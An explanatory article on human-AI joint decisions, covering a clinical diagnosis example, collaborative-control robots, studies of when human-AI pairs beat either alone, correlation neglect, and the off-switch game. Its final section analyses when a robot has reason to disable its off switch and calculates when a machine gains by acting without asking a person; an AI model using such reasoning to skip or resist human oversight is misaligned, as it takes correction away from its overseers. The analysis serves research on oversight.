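# Human-machine dialogue as a partnership: how people and AI systems can decide together when both make mistakes

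## What it means to treat a machine as a fallible partner

Human-machine dialogue is an exchange of turns between a person and a computer system, in which each turn takes its meaning from the ones before it. The exchange doesn't have to be spoken. In *Dialogue*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) also count choosing items from an on-screen menu as dialogue. They note that the computer can take the initiative too, for example with a pop-up window that asks the user to confirm a risky choice.

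People increasingly make decisions in dialogue with machines. Doctors read scans alongside diagnostic software, bank staff weigh loan applications that a model has already scored, and programmers accept or reject changes that an AI system proposes. In a joint decision, a person and a machine both contribute a judgment, whoever has the final say. Both make mistakes, often different ones, so each can catch some of the other's. Treating the machine as a fallible partner means arranging the dialogue so that each can question the other.

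### A doctor and a model

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department coughing and short of breath. A diagnostic model receives his chest X-ray, blood results and hospital record, and estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of a blood clot in the lung. The pneumonia estimate is based partly on a faint shadow behind the heart, where people easily miss things, and the doctor has missed it. But from talking to the patient and examining him, she knows that he got off a fourteen-hour flight two days ago and that his left calf is swollen. Neither fact is in the record, and both point to a clot, which she thinks is more likely.

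She could use the model in three ways. She could command it, having it measure the heart on the image or list earlier blood results while she does all the judging herself. She would then miss the shadow unless she thought to ask about that part of the image. She could supervise it, letting it read every X-ray and file its diagnosis while she watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. The swollen calf would then matter only if this patient happened to catch her attention. Or she could decide with it. Both would form a view of the patient, either could question the other, and the diagnosis would draw on both views. She may still sign the diagnosis, because final authority, the right to settle the matter when person and machine still disagree, is separate from contributing a judgment.

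Roboticists make much the same distinctions in teleoperation, the driving of vehicles from a distance. Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Robot as Partner*, contrast direct control, in which an operator steers by hand while watching a video display, with supervisory control, in which the operator divides the problem into tasks, assigns them to the robot and monitors it. Under either arrangement, if the operator fails to notice that the robot is ill-suited to the situation, the robot can only go on performing badly or stop. *Robot as Partner* proposes an alternative, collaborative control, which also lets the robot ask for help.

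### How each side goes wrong

The doctor and the model disagree, but the bare disagreement does not show what has gone wrong or what either should say next.

In the story, the person and the machine each lack a fact that the other has. Researchers speak of a broken-leg case when the person knows something decisive that the machine's method leaves out. The term comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema but doesn't account for his having just broken his leg. In such a case, it helps to tell the model the fact itself. "He has just flown and his calf is swollen" gives the model new information, while "I think it's a clot" only disagrees with its answer, and 70% may have been a good estimate given the information it had. Likewise, it helps if the model tells the person about the shadow behind the heart.

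More facts will not correct a bad inference. The doctor might wrongly assume that a normal temperature rules out pneumonia. The model might treat the mark that portable X-ray machines leave on an image as evidence of pneumonia, because the sickest patients in its training data were scanned in bed with those machines. To find such a mistake, the other party has to see the reasoning and challenge a particular step, for example by asking why the mark should count as evidence of pneumonia.

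Sometimes the doctor and the model both have the facts and reason well, but they are answering different questions. The model ranks diagnoses by probability, while the doctor wants to know what could kill this patient tonight. For that purpose, a 10% chance of a clot may matter more than a 70% chance of pneumonia. Exchanging evidence won't resolve the difference. One of them has to ask about the goal, for instance whether the doctor wants the most likely diagnosis or a list of dangerous ones to rule out first. A doctor can also misunderstand what a model's score measures.

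Both people and machines can misjudge how confident to be. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, so that things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A model whose 70% diagnoses are correct only half the time will mislead the doctor, even if its first choice is often right. A doctor who feels certain at first glance stops looking. Too little confidence also does damage because it leads people to drop correct answers. It helps to say how often the doctor or model has been right about similar patients at the same level of confidence.

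An interface that displays only a diagnosis and a percentage supports almost none of these remarks. The doctor can see that the model's diagnosis differs from hers, but not whether the model lacks a fact, has reasoned badly, is answering a different question or is overconfident.

### From symbiosis to mixed initiative

People hoped to think with computers before the equipment for it existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported an informal study of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and hours more converting six experimenters' results to a common measure. Once the results were comparable, he needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know.

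A computer could take over that work, but Licklider wanted more from it than clerical help. He distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In one, the person supplied all the initiative and the machine merely extended the arm or the eye. In the other, engineers had tried to automate everything, and people did whatever jobs were left over. In a symbiosis, people would set the goals, frame hypotheses, judge the results and step in when something very improbable happened. The computer would test the hypotheses against data and find flaws in the reasoning. Licklider expected the human contributions to be "approximate and fallible, but leading". He worried less about the machine's errors, although he mentioned a geometry program that made mistakes similar to those of Brooklyn high school students. He thought computers were very fast and accurate, but liable to halt in cases nobody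 had foreseen. He gave them a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which is the work the model in the emergency department does.

In a 1962 report, Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute imagined an architect working at a large display, with a computer as his "clerk". In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of such proposals, explains that Engelbart's unit of design was a human together with language, artifacts, methods and training. The computer is one component of that system, and it is the person who becomes more capable.

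By the 1990s software had begun to guess what its users wanted, and it often guessed badly. Some researchers responded by working on better automated assistants, others by giving users better direct control. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) offered twelve principles for combining the two. Mixed initiative means that either side may start or redirect the exchange. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked, or filled in an appointment without asking, depending on that estimate and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting. If it asked and the user was too busy to reply, its animated character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If it could not work out the day of a meeting,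 it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

Nearly all of this guards against only one error, the system misunderstanding the user's goal. LookOut could be wrong about what the user wanted, but its design didn't account for the user's answer being wrong.

### A robot that questions its operator

Collaborative control, which Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur introduced in 1999, does allow for that doubt. The robot still follows a strategy that the human sets, but it can treat the human as an "imprecise, limited source of planning and information" and can follow or modify the human's advice (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001, *Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation*).

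*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes a system in which an operator drives a small wheeled robot from a handheld computer. The two cannot converse freely; the robot asks questions from a fixed list, each answered with yes, no or a number. When part of the robot's software cannot resolve a problem, it sends a question to a program called the query manager, along with a priority, an expiry time, and the accuracy and expertise the answer requires. The query manager orders the questions by urgency and discards any that have expired. When the operator signals that they are free, it selects a question that suits that operator.

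The designers rated three types of user for accuracy and expertise, each from 0 to 100, to match questions to people. A novice gets 30 on both scales, a scientist gets 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and an expert gets 100 on both. "Can I drive through?", which comes with a camera image, requires 50 on each scale. A request for permission to switch off the safeguards after a stop for collision danger requires an accuracy of 100. A request to come over and help with stalled motors has no required rating, since anyone can do it. The ratings stay fixed during use, so the robot allows for human error based on assumptions about a type of person, and a novice who answers twenty questions correctly is still rated 30.

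In one office test, the researchers put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. When the sonar detected an obstacle, the robot stopped, sent the operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator could see from the picture that the obstacle didn't matter and answered yes, so the robot drove on.

A missing reply need not stop the robot either, because Fong and colleagues designed it so that silence can raise its level of autonomy and leave it to work on the problem alone. In a later study, however, one volunteer's silence did stop it. For *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) observed and interviewed eight volunteers, for about an hour each, as they drove the robot around a cluttered laboratory. The researchers triggered extra questions by feeding false readings into the system. One volunteer grew tired of answering and began to ignore the robot, until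 its safeguards halted it and it would not move without a reply.

That study also shows that a person can give a bad answer that looks valid. At the same point in every session, the robot reported that it had stopped because of high temperature and asked for a new safety limit. A volunteer with the pseudonym Janeway set the limit "really high so I won't be bothered again". Another, Worf, raised it slightly and expected the robot to ask again later. Both numbers were valid, and nothing in Janeway's showed that she had chosen it to avoid further questions. Other volunteers missed questions altogether because the only sign of one was a small blinking indicator.

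Novices told the researchers that the dialogue helped them understand the robot's problems. This is evidence that people can work with a machine that asks questions, but it does not show that they make better decisions that way. Fong and colleagues wrote in 2001 that joint problem solving generally gives better results than a human or robot working alone, but they gave no figures to support this.

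### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether to call such a machine a partner. Tong traces the disagreement to the 1960s, contrasting Licklider's view of the machine as a colleague with Engelbart's view of it as a tool. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because Tong describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, whereas Licklider left the goals, the criteria and the evaluation to people. Still, both camps exist, and each has a serious argument.

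The case for calling the machine a "tool" rests on responsibility. In a keynote on human-centered AI, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman says that only humans are legally and morally liable. If the man in the emergency department gets the wrong drug, the doctor or the hospital must answer for it, and a doctor who thinks of the model as a colleague may feel less responsible. Shneiderman also rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less control. Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

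The argument for calling a machine a "teammate" is that a tool depends on someone using it properly. Fong and colleagues argue that a robot built as a tool can perform only as well as its operator's skill and its interface allow, and that it usually cannot ask for help even when it detects that it is doing badly. In the hospital, a doctor who has not seen the shadow behind the heart has no reason to ask about it, so someone or something else has to bring it up.

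These arguments are compatible, because a machine can raise questions and objections without carrying responsibility for the outcome. Fong and colleagues themselves wrote of robots as partners "if not as peers". The harder issue is whether dialogue gives people a false picture of the machine, and comments from Fong's volunteers lend Shneiderman some support. One thought that the robot, when "not happy" with an answer, would keep asking until the user gave in. Another said that it "seems to decide how to use me". In fact, the robot had cautious safeguards, and its fluctuating battery voltage repeatedly triggered the same question.

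Calling a machine a fallible partner does not guarantee synergy, in which the pair is more accurate together than either is alone. Tong reports that in decision tasks, teams of humans and AI tend to do worse than the AI by itself.

### The course of a joint decision

In the emergency department example, a joint decision might begin with a question from the model about recent travel or the patient's legs, which the record doesn't mention, provided the answer is worth the interruption. The doctor and the model then each give a diagnosis, a degree of confidence and the reasons for it. They may still disagree. The flight and the swollen calf have raised the model's estimate of the probability of a clot, but it still favors pneumonia, based on the shadow behind the heart.

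Now the doctor has to decide whether to challenge it. She might ask what else could cause a shadow there, or whether the model's training data included many patients with both conditions. She might also give way because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output over one's own right judgment.

A CT scan may settle the question, but treatment sometimes has to start before the scan. If the doctor treats for a clot against the model's advice, her decision is an override, a final decision that goes against the machine's output. The patient, who only described his symptoms, may later want to appeal. Whether he can depends on the system's contestability, which means that people can challenge an outcome and have it changed. He would need to know that a model was involved, what it recommended and why the doctor did something else, and someone would need the power to review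 his case.

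## When two fallible judges do better than one

Suppose the doctor and the model from the emergency department each diagnose the same 100 patients, and each gets 80 right. If they are wrong about the same 20 patients, conferring won't help much, because neither has the right answer. If they are wrong about different patients, they agree on 60 diagnoses, all correct, and disagree on the other 40, where one of them is right each time. They would get all 100 right if they settled every disagreement correctly, and 60 if they settled every one wrongly. Always siding with the doctor would get them 80, and tossing a coin would get them about the same.

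Making different mistakes therefore only gives a person and an AI the chance to achieve synergy, which means doing better together than the better of the two does alone. When they disagree, they also have to side often enough with the one who is right. On average, the pairs that researchers have measured don't do better than their better member.

### Eight reliance patterns

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out the exact conditions under which a pair does better than one judge alone. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. For each case they record whether the person's unaided judgment, the machine's judgment and the final decision were right, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This gives eight possible reliance patterns. If the man with the swollen calf does have a clot,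 a doctor who keeps her diagnosis when the model disagrees produces the pattern 101. If she defers to the model, she produces 100, which indicates automation bias.

The table lists the patterns, with the number of times each occurred in two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
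| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overrode the machine | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person rightly gave way to the machine | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person wrongly gave way to the machine | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | The person rightly overrode the machine | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |

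Campagner and colleagues define two conditions on how a pair settles its disagreements. Human Correction holds if the machine is more often wrong than right when the final decision sides with the person against it, which means that pattern 101 is more common than 010. Algorithmic Correction holds if the person is more often wrong than right when the final decision sides with the machine against them, which means that 011 is more common than 100.

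Human Correction is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. A doctor who overrides the model ten times in a year and is right six times meets it, even if she leaves a hundred of the model's errors uncorrected.

The condition also makes precise an old worry about broken-leg cases. Campagner and colleagues use that term for any case in which the person correctly catches the machine's error, whether or not a missing fact was the reason. People who override a formula usually believe they have found such a case, but sometimes they are wrong. Human Correction requires them to be right about this more often than they are wrong.

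### Why disagreements decide the matter

Let P(101) be the share of all cases with the pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the machine is right in the four with 1 in the middle:

Joint accuracy = P(001) + P(011) + P(101) + P(111)

Machine's accuracy = P(010) + P(011) + P(110) + P(111)

P(011) and P(111) appear in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

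Joint accuracy − machine's accuracy = [P(101) − P(010)] + [P(001) − P(110)]

The same steps for the person give:

Joint accuracy − person's accuracy = [P(011) − P(100)] + [P(001) − P(110)]

Under a condition that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement, whenever the person and the machine give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision. The patterns 001 and 110 then never occur, so the last bracket in each line is zero. The pair beats the machine exactly when P(101) is greater than P(010), which is Human Correction. It beats the person exactly when P(011) is greater than P(100), which is Algorithmic Correction. This gives their Theorem 1, that under Agreement a pair achieves synergy if and only if both kinds of correction hold.

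Cases that everyone gets right do not add to the benefit of deciding together. If a machine becomes more accurate by mastering cases that its users already handle well, the pair gains nothing.

If the machine is more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs checking. In that case, P(010) + P(011) is greater than P(100) + P(101), which rearranges to P(011) − P(100) > P(101) − P(010). If the right-hand side is positive, Human Correction holds, and the left-hand side must also be positive, so Algorithmic Correction holds too. If the person is more accurate, only Algorithmic Correction needs checking.

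In practice, people sometimes abandon an answer that the machine shares. A later theorem in the same paper covers this case by keeping the last bracket. Under that theorem, the pair achieves synergy when both sums are above zero.

The theorems follow from the definitions and hold for any set of cases, so no experiment could refute them. A hospital that records the first judgment, the machine's output, the final decision and the correct answer can use them to find out which kind of correction is failing, but they don't show how to get a doctor to override the machine wisely. The sums also give every error the same weight, which is a limitation in medicine because a missed clot counts the same as an unnecessary scan.

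### Knees and colons

In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. They gave their own diagnosis, saw the system's, and then made a final decision. They disagreed with the system 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases. They were right in 202 of the 440 and wrong in 238, so Human Correction failed. They also lost a little accuracy by changing diagnoses on which they and the system had agreed, abandoning a correct one 11 times and correcting a wrong one only once.

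Putting the counts into the formula gives (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46. The final decisions included 46 fewer correct answers than the machine's, out of 1,548, so the radiologists would have reached an accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.77 if they had accepted everything the machine proposed. Algorithmic Correction did hold, by 46 to 21, and the joint accuracy was still slightly better than the radiologists' unaided 0.76.

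In the colorectal study, by contrast, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool that was less accurate than they were (0.73 against 0.77). They were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they overrode the tool, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they deferred to it. Their second thoughts helped 245 times and hurt 173 times. Their joint accuracy was 0.80, higher than either alone, so an AI tool can improve its users' decisions even when it is less accurate than they are.

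### The dominance trap

Three of the seven studies showed synergy. Campagner and colleagues give the accuracies; the last two columns of this table follow from their counts.

| Study | Person alone | Machine alone | Joint | Disagreements in which clinicians kept their own answer | Share of those in which they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 68% | 41% |
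| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 70% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 74% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 47% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 56% | 83% |

The machine was more accurate than the clinicians in the four studies without synergy, where Human Correction failed, and less accurate in the three with synergy. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 judgments by seven orthopedists.

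Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which people rely on a machine with a strong advantage and stop correcting it, so its remaining errors go through. Their counts don't fit this well, because where synergy failed, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They were poor at choosing when to override the machine. The knee radiologists were right in 46% of their overrides, compared with about 44% if they had picked the same number of disagreements at random.

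The trap has a simpler explanation. As the machine gets stronger, it is right in a larger share of disagreements, so the person has to choose more carefully when to override it. In the bleeding study, the machine was right in 1,025 of 1,510 disagreements, so a clinician overriding at random would have been wrong about two times in three. The clinicians did better than that, but not well enough to avoid the trap.

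Over-reliance may still be common elsewhere. All seven studies had clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's, which could have made them cling to their own. Where people see the machine's answer first, researchers cannot compute reliance patterns, because they have no unaided judgment to compare. The studies also differ in task, setting and whether the AI was real, so we cannot conclude from them that the machine's strength caused the failures.

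The ulcerative colitis study shows why it can be misleading to judge people by how often they take good advice. When the machine was right and the clinicians were wrong, they rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times, which is poor by the usual standard of appropriate reliance. The clinicians and the machine still did better together than either did alone, because the clinicians also correctly overrode the machine 494 times, which more than made up for the 345 correct answers they rejected.

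### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same division in a much larger set of experiments. They registered their plan in advance and searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, yielding 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments.

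The analysis used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results, to compare experiments with different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Most studies of AI assistance compare the pair only with unaided people, which is one reason the technology can look successful even when the pair does worse than the AI alone.

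The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

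Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis that fits this idea. Non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because even a skilled person has fewer errors to catch when the machine is stronger.

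Decision tasks, in which people chose from fixed options, showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. The results therefore mostly describe people making decisions with AI advice.

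These results also involve older machines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly involve systems that sort things into categories. There were signs of change even within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Participants also had little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and that none compared people who received such feedback with people who didn't. The evidence includes almost nobody like a radiologist who has worked with the same software for two years and seen how its mistakes turned out.

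Newer AI systems have not removed the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 experiment in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 review by the same group, updates as new studies appear. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes, and people working with AI did better than unaided people by 0.53. In the 171 that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.35. The confidence interval overlaps with that of the earlier −0.23, so this is not good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but there is no sign of synergy on average.

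A hospital can learn little about its own case from an average, though. Some pairs do achieve synergy, and according to statistical tests in both reviews, more than 90% of the variation among results comes from real differences between experiments rather than from chance.

### When both judges see the same evidence

Agreement between a person and a machine may be very weak evidence that they are right, even though each seems to confirm the other.

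Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor flags 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. An AI system has the same rates. Among a million people, the doctor flags 700 of the 1,000 who are ill and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are well, so a patient she flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI judges independently, it also flags 490 of those 700 and about 100 of those 9,990, so a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill.

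If the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and responds to the same features, it flags exactly the patients she flagged, and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83%. She has counted the same evidence twice, a mistake researchers call correlation neglect.

Double counting can also reverse a decision. Suppose the man in the emergency department is at first equally likely to have a clot or pneumonia. On their own, the flight and the swollen calf would make a clot three times as likely as pneumonia, and the shadow behind the heart would make pneumonia twice as likely as a clot. Together, they make the odds 3 to 2 in favor of a clot. The model has pointed out the shadow, and the doctor has taken it into account. If she then also treats the model's verdict of pneumonia as new evidence of the same strength, she counts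 the shadow twice. The odds become 4 to 3 in favor of pneumonia, and she treats him for pneumonia.

In November 2026 MIT announced a result about this problem. As Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, put it, even the most capable assistant won't improve accuracy if people don't realize that it is telling them what they already know. The paper behind the announcement is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, the person and the AI each hold some number of clues about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap simply adds its evidence to their own. Their chance of being right is then

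Φ( (h + a) / √(2(h + a + 2λa)) )

Here h and a measure the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. The term 2λa is the penalty for double counting.

Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone (h = 1) and already has 90% of the AI's clues. If the AI alone is right 59% of the time, the formula gives the pair an accuracy of 75.4%. With a better AI, right 65% of the time, the pair's accuracy drops to 75.1%. The better AI provides more information, but nearly all of it repeats what the person knows, and it more often outweighs the evidence that only the person has. The pair gets back to 76% only when the AI alone reaches about 74%, and improving the AI beyond that makes the pair more accurate.

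So a stronger AI can make a joint decision worse, but only within a limited range, and in this example the loss is about one percentage point. The announcement, in the version WebWire distributed, makes the broader claim that a pair with high overlap and strong correlation neglect does worse than either would alone, and does even worse if the AI is more capable. In the paper's main results on accuracy, however, the pair can do worse than the person or worse than the AI, but never worse than both.

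Distrust offers some protection against a weak AI. If the person gives the AI's evidence only a fraction β of its proper weight, a weak AI does harm only when the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. But the same distrust wastes good advice when the AI is strong and has information the person lacks. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never lose accuracy by listening to the AI.

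Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. With help, the workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Those paired with GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Those paired with the smaller Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as that model alone.

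This experiment could not confirm the harm from shared evidence because the estimated overlap was too small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The workers' main fault was giving the AI too little weight, about a quarter of what it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up with its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed each worker's stated confidence against the model's record on the question took GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

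Radiology offers better evidence that AI advice can do harm. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI system read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but showing them its assessments did not improve their performance on average. According to an interview about the work from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, access to the AI made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Amin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of correlation neglect, but the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight overall, so the two errors are hard to separate.

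One remedy, proposed by Kong and colleagues, is to train AI systems to predict what people miss, which reduces the overlap even if the AI becomes no more accurate. It would also help to show the doctor in the emergency department what the model's 70% was based on, so that she could avoid counting the shadow twice.

Another option is to divide the cases between people and the AI instead of combining their judgments. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that the best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and passed the uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. But in a dialogue, a machine can offer much more than a prediction. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which extends the ChatBench results,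 found that people working with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues had found otherwise, using only the exchanges in which the AI committed to a definite answer. The 2026 paper also found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, where copying its answer would not have helped.

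## When the machine should ask before it acts

A question takes a person's time and attention, so it is worth asking only if some answer would change what the machine does. Suppose the model in the emergency department can ask the doctor whether the coughing man has traveled recently. The question may be worth the interruption if the model would recommend a scan for a clot after a yes and antibiotics after a no, but not if it would recommend the scan either way.

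In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement that an answer brings, averaged over the possible answers. Horvitz's LookOut weighed something like this before interrupting an email user. When the person answering can make mistakes, the machine also has to allow for a wrong answer.

### The off-switch game

A robot that lets a person decide whether to switch it off is asking an extreme kind of question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal seems to have a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

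In their game, the robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the person. U may be negative, which means that the action would do harm. The person can tell whether she wants the action but cannot write down her preferences in full, so the robot has only a range of guesses about U. It can do one of three things:

- act without consulting her, which yields U
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off
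- switch itself off, which yields 0

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game applies whenever a machine can leave a decision to a person, even if there is no literal switch. It applies, for example, to a diagnostic model that could order a scan itself or ask the doctor first.

Write E[U] for the average of U over the robot's guesses. Acting at once is worth E[U], and stopping is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, she lets the action through when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot therefore gets U or 0, whichever is larger, every time:

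Value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average is never smaller than E[U] or 0. Waiting for a perfect judge is therefore never worse on average than acting at once or doing nothing. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers both help and harm possible, even if it is 99% sure the action will help.

The gain from asking a person first depends on what the robot would have done by itself. If it would have acted, the gain is the harm the person prevents, which is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. If it would have stopped, the gain is the benefit from actions the person allows.

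The robot has a reason to wait only because her choice depends on U, which makes being switched off evidence that the action was bad. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would yield U some of the time and 0 the rest. On average, that is never better than acting or stopping, whichever has the higher expected value.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a machine that couldn't ask should act. If it can ask a person who always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is harmful, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking adds 6 points because it avoids the expected loss of 0.2 × 30.

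Now let the judge be right with probability q, whether the action is good or harmful. She approves a good action with probability q and a harmful one with probability 1 − q:

Value of asking = 0.8 × 10 × q − 0.2 × 30 × (1 − q) = 14q − 6

Asking is worth more than the 2 points from acting at once only if q, the probability that the judge is right, is greater than 8/14, or about 0.57. Asking is worth 5.2 points if she is right 80% of the time, but only 1 point if she is right half the time, in which case the machine would do better to act without her.

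The calculations below keep the payoffs at +10 and −30 and change only the machine's estimate of the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Gain over the better of acting and stopping | How often a fallible judge must be right for asking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 5 | 5 | 75% |
| 75% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
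| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 97% |

Asking is most useful when the action has a 75% chance of being good, because acting and stopping are then equally good and any real information can tip the choice. As the machine becomes more confident that the action is good, the judge is less likely to prevent harm and more likely to block a good action by mistake. At 99%, asking a judge who is right 95% of the time gives worse results on average than acting without asking. A badly calibrated machine therefore asks at the wrong times. If it puts the probability at 99% when 80% would be accurate, it doesn't ask, even though a good judge would have improved the decision.

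The value of asking a person depends on which mistakes she makes, but q measures only how often she is right. In the first example, a person who approves everything is right 80% of the time, which is above 0.57, yet asking her adds nothing because the machine would have acted anyway. If she stops a share r of the harmful actions and wrongly stops a share v of the good ones, asking gains 6r − 8v. A cautious judge who stops every harmful action and 35% of the good ones is right only 72% of the time, but asking her gains 3.2 points. So a developer who wants to know whether approval requests help has to count the harmful actions that people stopped.

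### When the person errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated human error a little differently. They assumed that the robot's guesses about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the person is more likely to approve an action the better it is. The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(overruled)

The slope is how steeply her chance of approving rises as U rises, so it measures how well her answers track what is good for her. P(overruled) is the chance that she rejects the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions to overrule it aren't random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were. Δ can fall below zero when the robot is very sure, which makes σ² small, or when her answers have little to do with U, which makes the slope close to zero. When Δ is negative, the robot does better to go ahead,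 or to stop, without consulting her.

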